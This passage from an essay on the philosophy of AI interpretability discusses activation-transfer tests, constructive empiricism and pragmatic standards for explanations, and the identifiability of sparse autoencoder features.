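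Quirke tested about eight combinations of model and task and found no attention heads that clearly transferred a computation. To check that his method could detect such a transfer, he applied it to vectors already known to carry a task into a prompt that didn't specify one, and the method detected the transfer. In small networks he trained himself, it found a transferable state in one of three training runs. These checks make a simple failure of the method less likely, but neither reproduces the main experiment, where the moved activation has to override an instruction in the prompt.

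The result shows that passing the three usual tests doesn't imply passing the fourth. The heads may still have a role in arithmetic. A head might select the operation only in combination with information elsewhere in its own prompt, in which case moving its activation alone would fail. Transfer is a good test of whether a head carries a portable instruction, but other claims about its role need other tests. Researchers also need suitable controls. Without comparing prompts for the same operation, Quirke might have drawn the wrong conclusion from a rise of 1.209.

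### Is prediction or control enough?

Some researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique or even true, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view sympathetically. Makelov's team showed that patching can use dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues then defended a method open to this criticism, partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. Someone who wants a steering vector only to make a model refuse dangerous requests may not care whether the model ordinarily uses that direction.

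Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism provides a more principled version. In his view, science aims for empirically adequate theories, which are right about everything observable. Someone can accept a theory for this reason without believing its claims about unobservable things. Similarly, a researcher could accept either algorithm as a correct summary of the XOR network's activations and the effects of interventions, without believing that the network "really" follows one of them.

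Researchers can read every activation in a network, so the line between observable and unobservable falls in an unusual place. A constructive empiricist would therefore still require an explanation to be right about the internals, but could decline to believe an interpretation that goes beyond the activations and their effects, such as the claim that one algorithm is the network's real method or that a state stands for truth.

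This is a good reply to the XOR results, where the rival explanations agree about the behaviour that researchers tested. It is less helpful in Mahale's study, because his circuits made different predictions. They tended to be right about different examples, and after he accounted for how often each was right, they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of about 0.015). Someone who wants only to predict the model's behaviour would still have to choose between them.

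The pragmatic view also requires induction. A theory is empirically adequate only if it's right about all the relevant observations, including those nobody has made yet. Researchers can test a network on all four inputs to XOR, but they can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They need some reason to expect that a steering vector will work on the rest.

Neel Nanda and others recommend judging interpretability methods by whether they succeed at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success at a test task is informative about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would work in the test but fail in use. They note that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. But a user doesn't have to rule out every rival explanation, because some differ only in ways that don't matter in practice. Joshi and colleagues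 themselves suggest that steering may require researchers to identify only a group of related directions, while editing a particular fact may require them to find the exact one. Under the pragmatic view, researchers therefore have less to establish, by an amount that depends on their purpose.

### Naming an assumption and showing that it holds

A researcher can follow Lin and Liu's rule and still reach a false conclusion, because disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true. Such a rule has the form "if the assumptions *A* hold, then this evidence supports this claim". The conditional may apply to every network, but to draw the conclusion about a particular network, a researcher also needs evidence that *A* holds for that network, which the rule doesn't supply. The rule resembles the uniformity requirement that Norton criticised, which works only once someone has specified the respects in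 which the samples are uniform.

Sometimes mathematics can reveal what the missing fact would have to be. Suppose an autoencoder turns each activation *x* into a list of numbers *r(x)*, and a decoder *q* turns the list back into an approximation of *x*. Joshi and colleagues point out that for any reversible way *a* of mixing the numbers,

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)).

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations equally well if its encoder mixes the numbers it outputs and its decoder unmixes them. For example, if one number measures the loudness of speech in a recording and another the loudness of music, their sum and difference contain the same information. Good reconstruction is therefore no reason to prefer "speech" and "music" to the two mixtures.

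Training the autoencoder to use few numbers at a time can select the right features if the data are suitable. When most recordings contain only speech or only music, the unmixed version needs one number for most recordings and the mixed version needs two. But if speech and music always occur together and are equally loud, their difference is always zero. The mixed version then needs only one number while the unmixed version needs two, so the same training selects the wrong features.

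Joshi and colleagues cite a theorem by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues that gives such a condition. If the underlying properties vary enough across contexts, certain methods will recover them, apart from their order and scale. To use the theorem, researchers have to find out whether the properties vary enough in their own data, which is difficult when they don't yet know what the properties are. Even then, they would only have identified features of the activations, and they would still have to intervene to show that the network uses those features.
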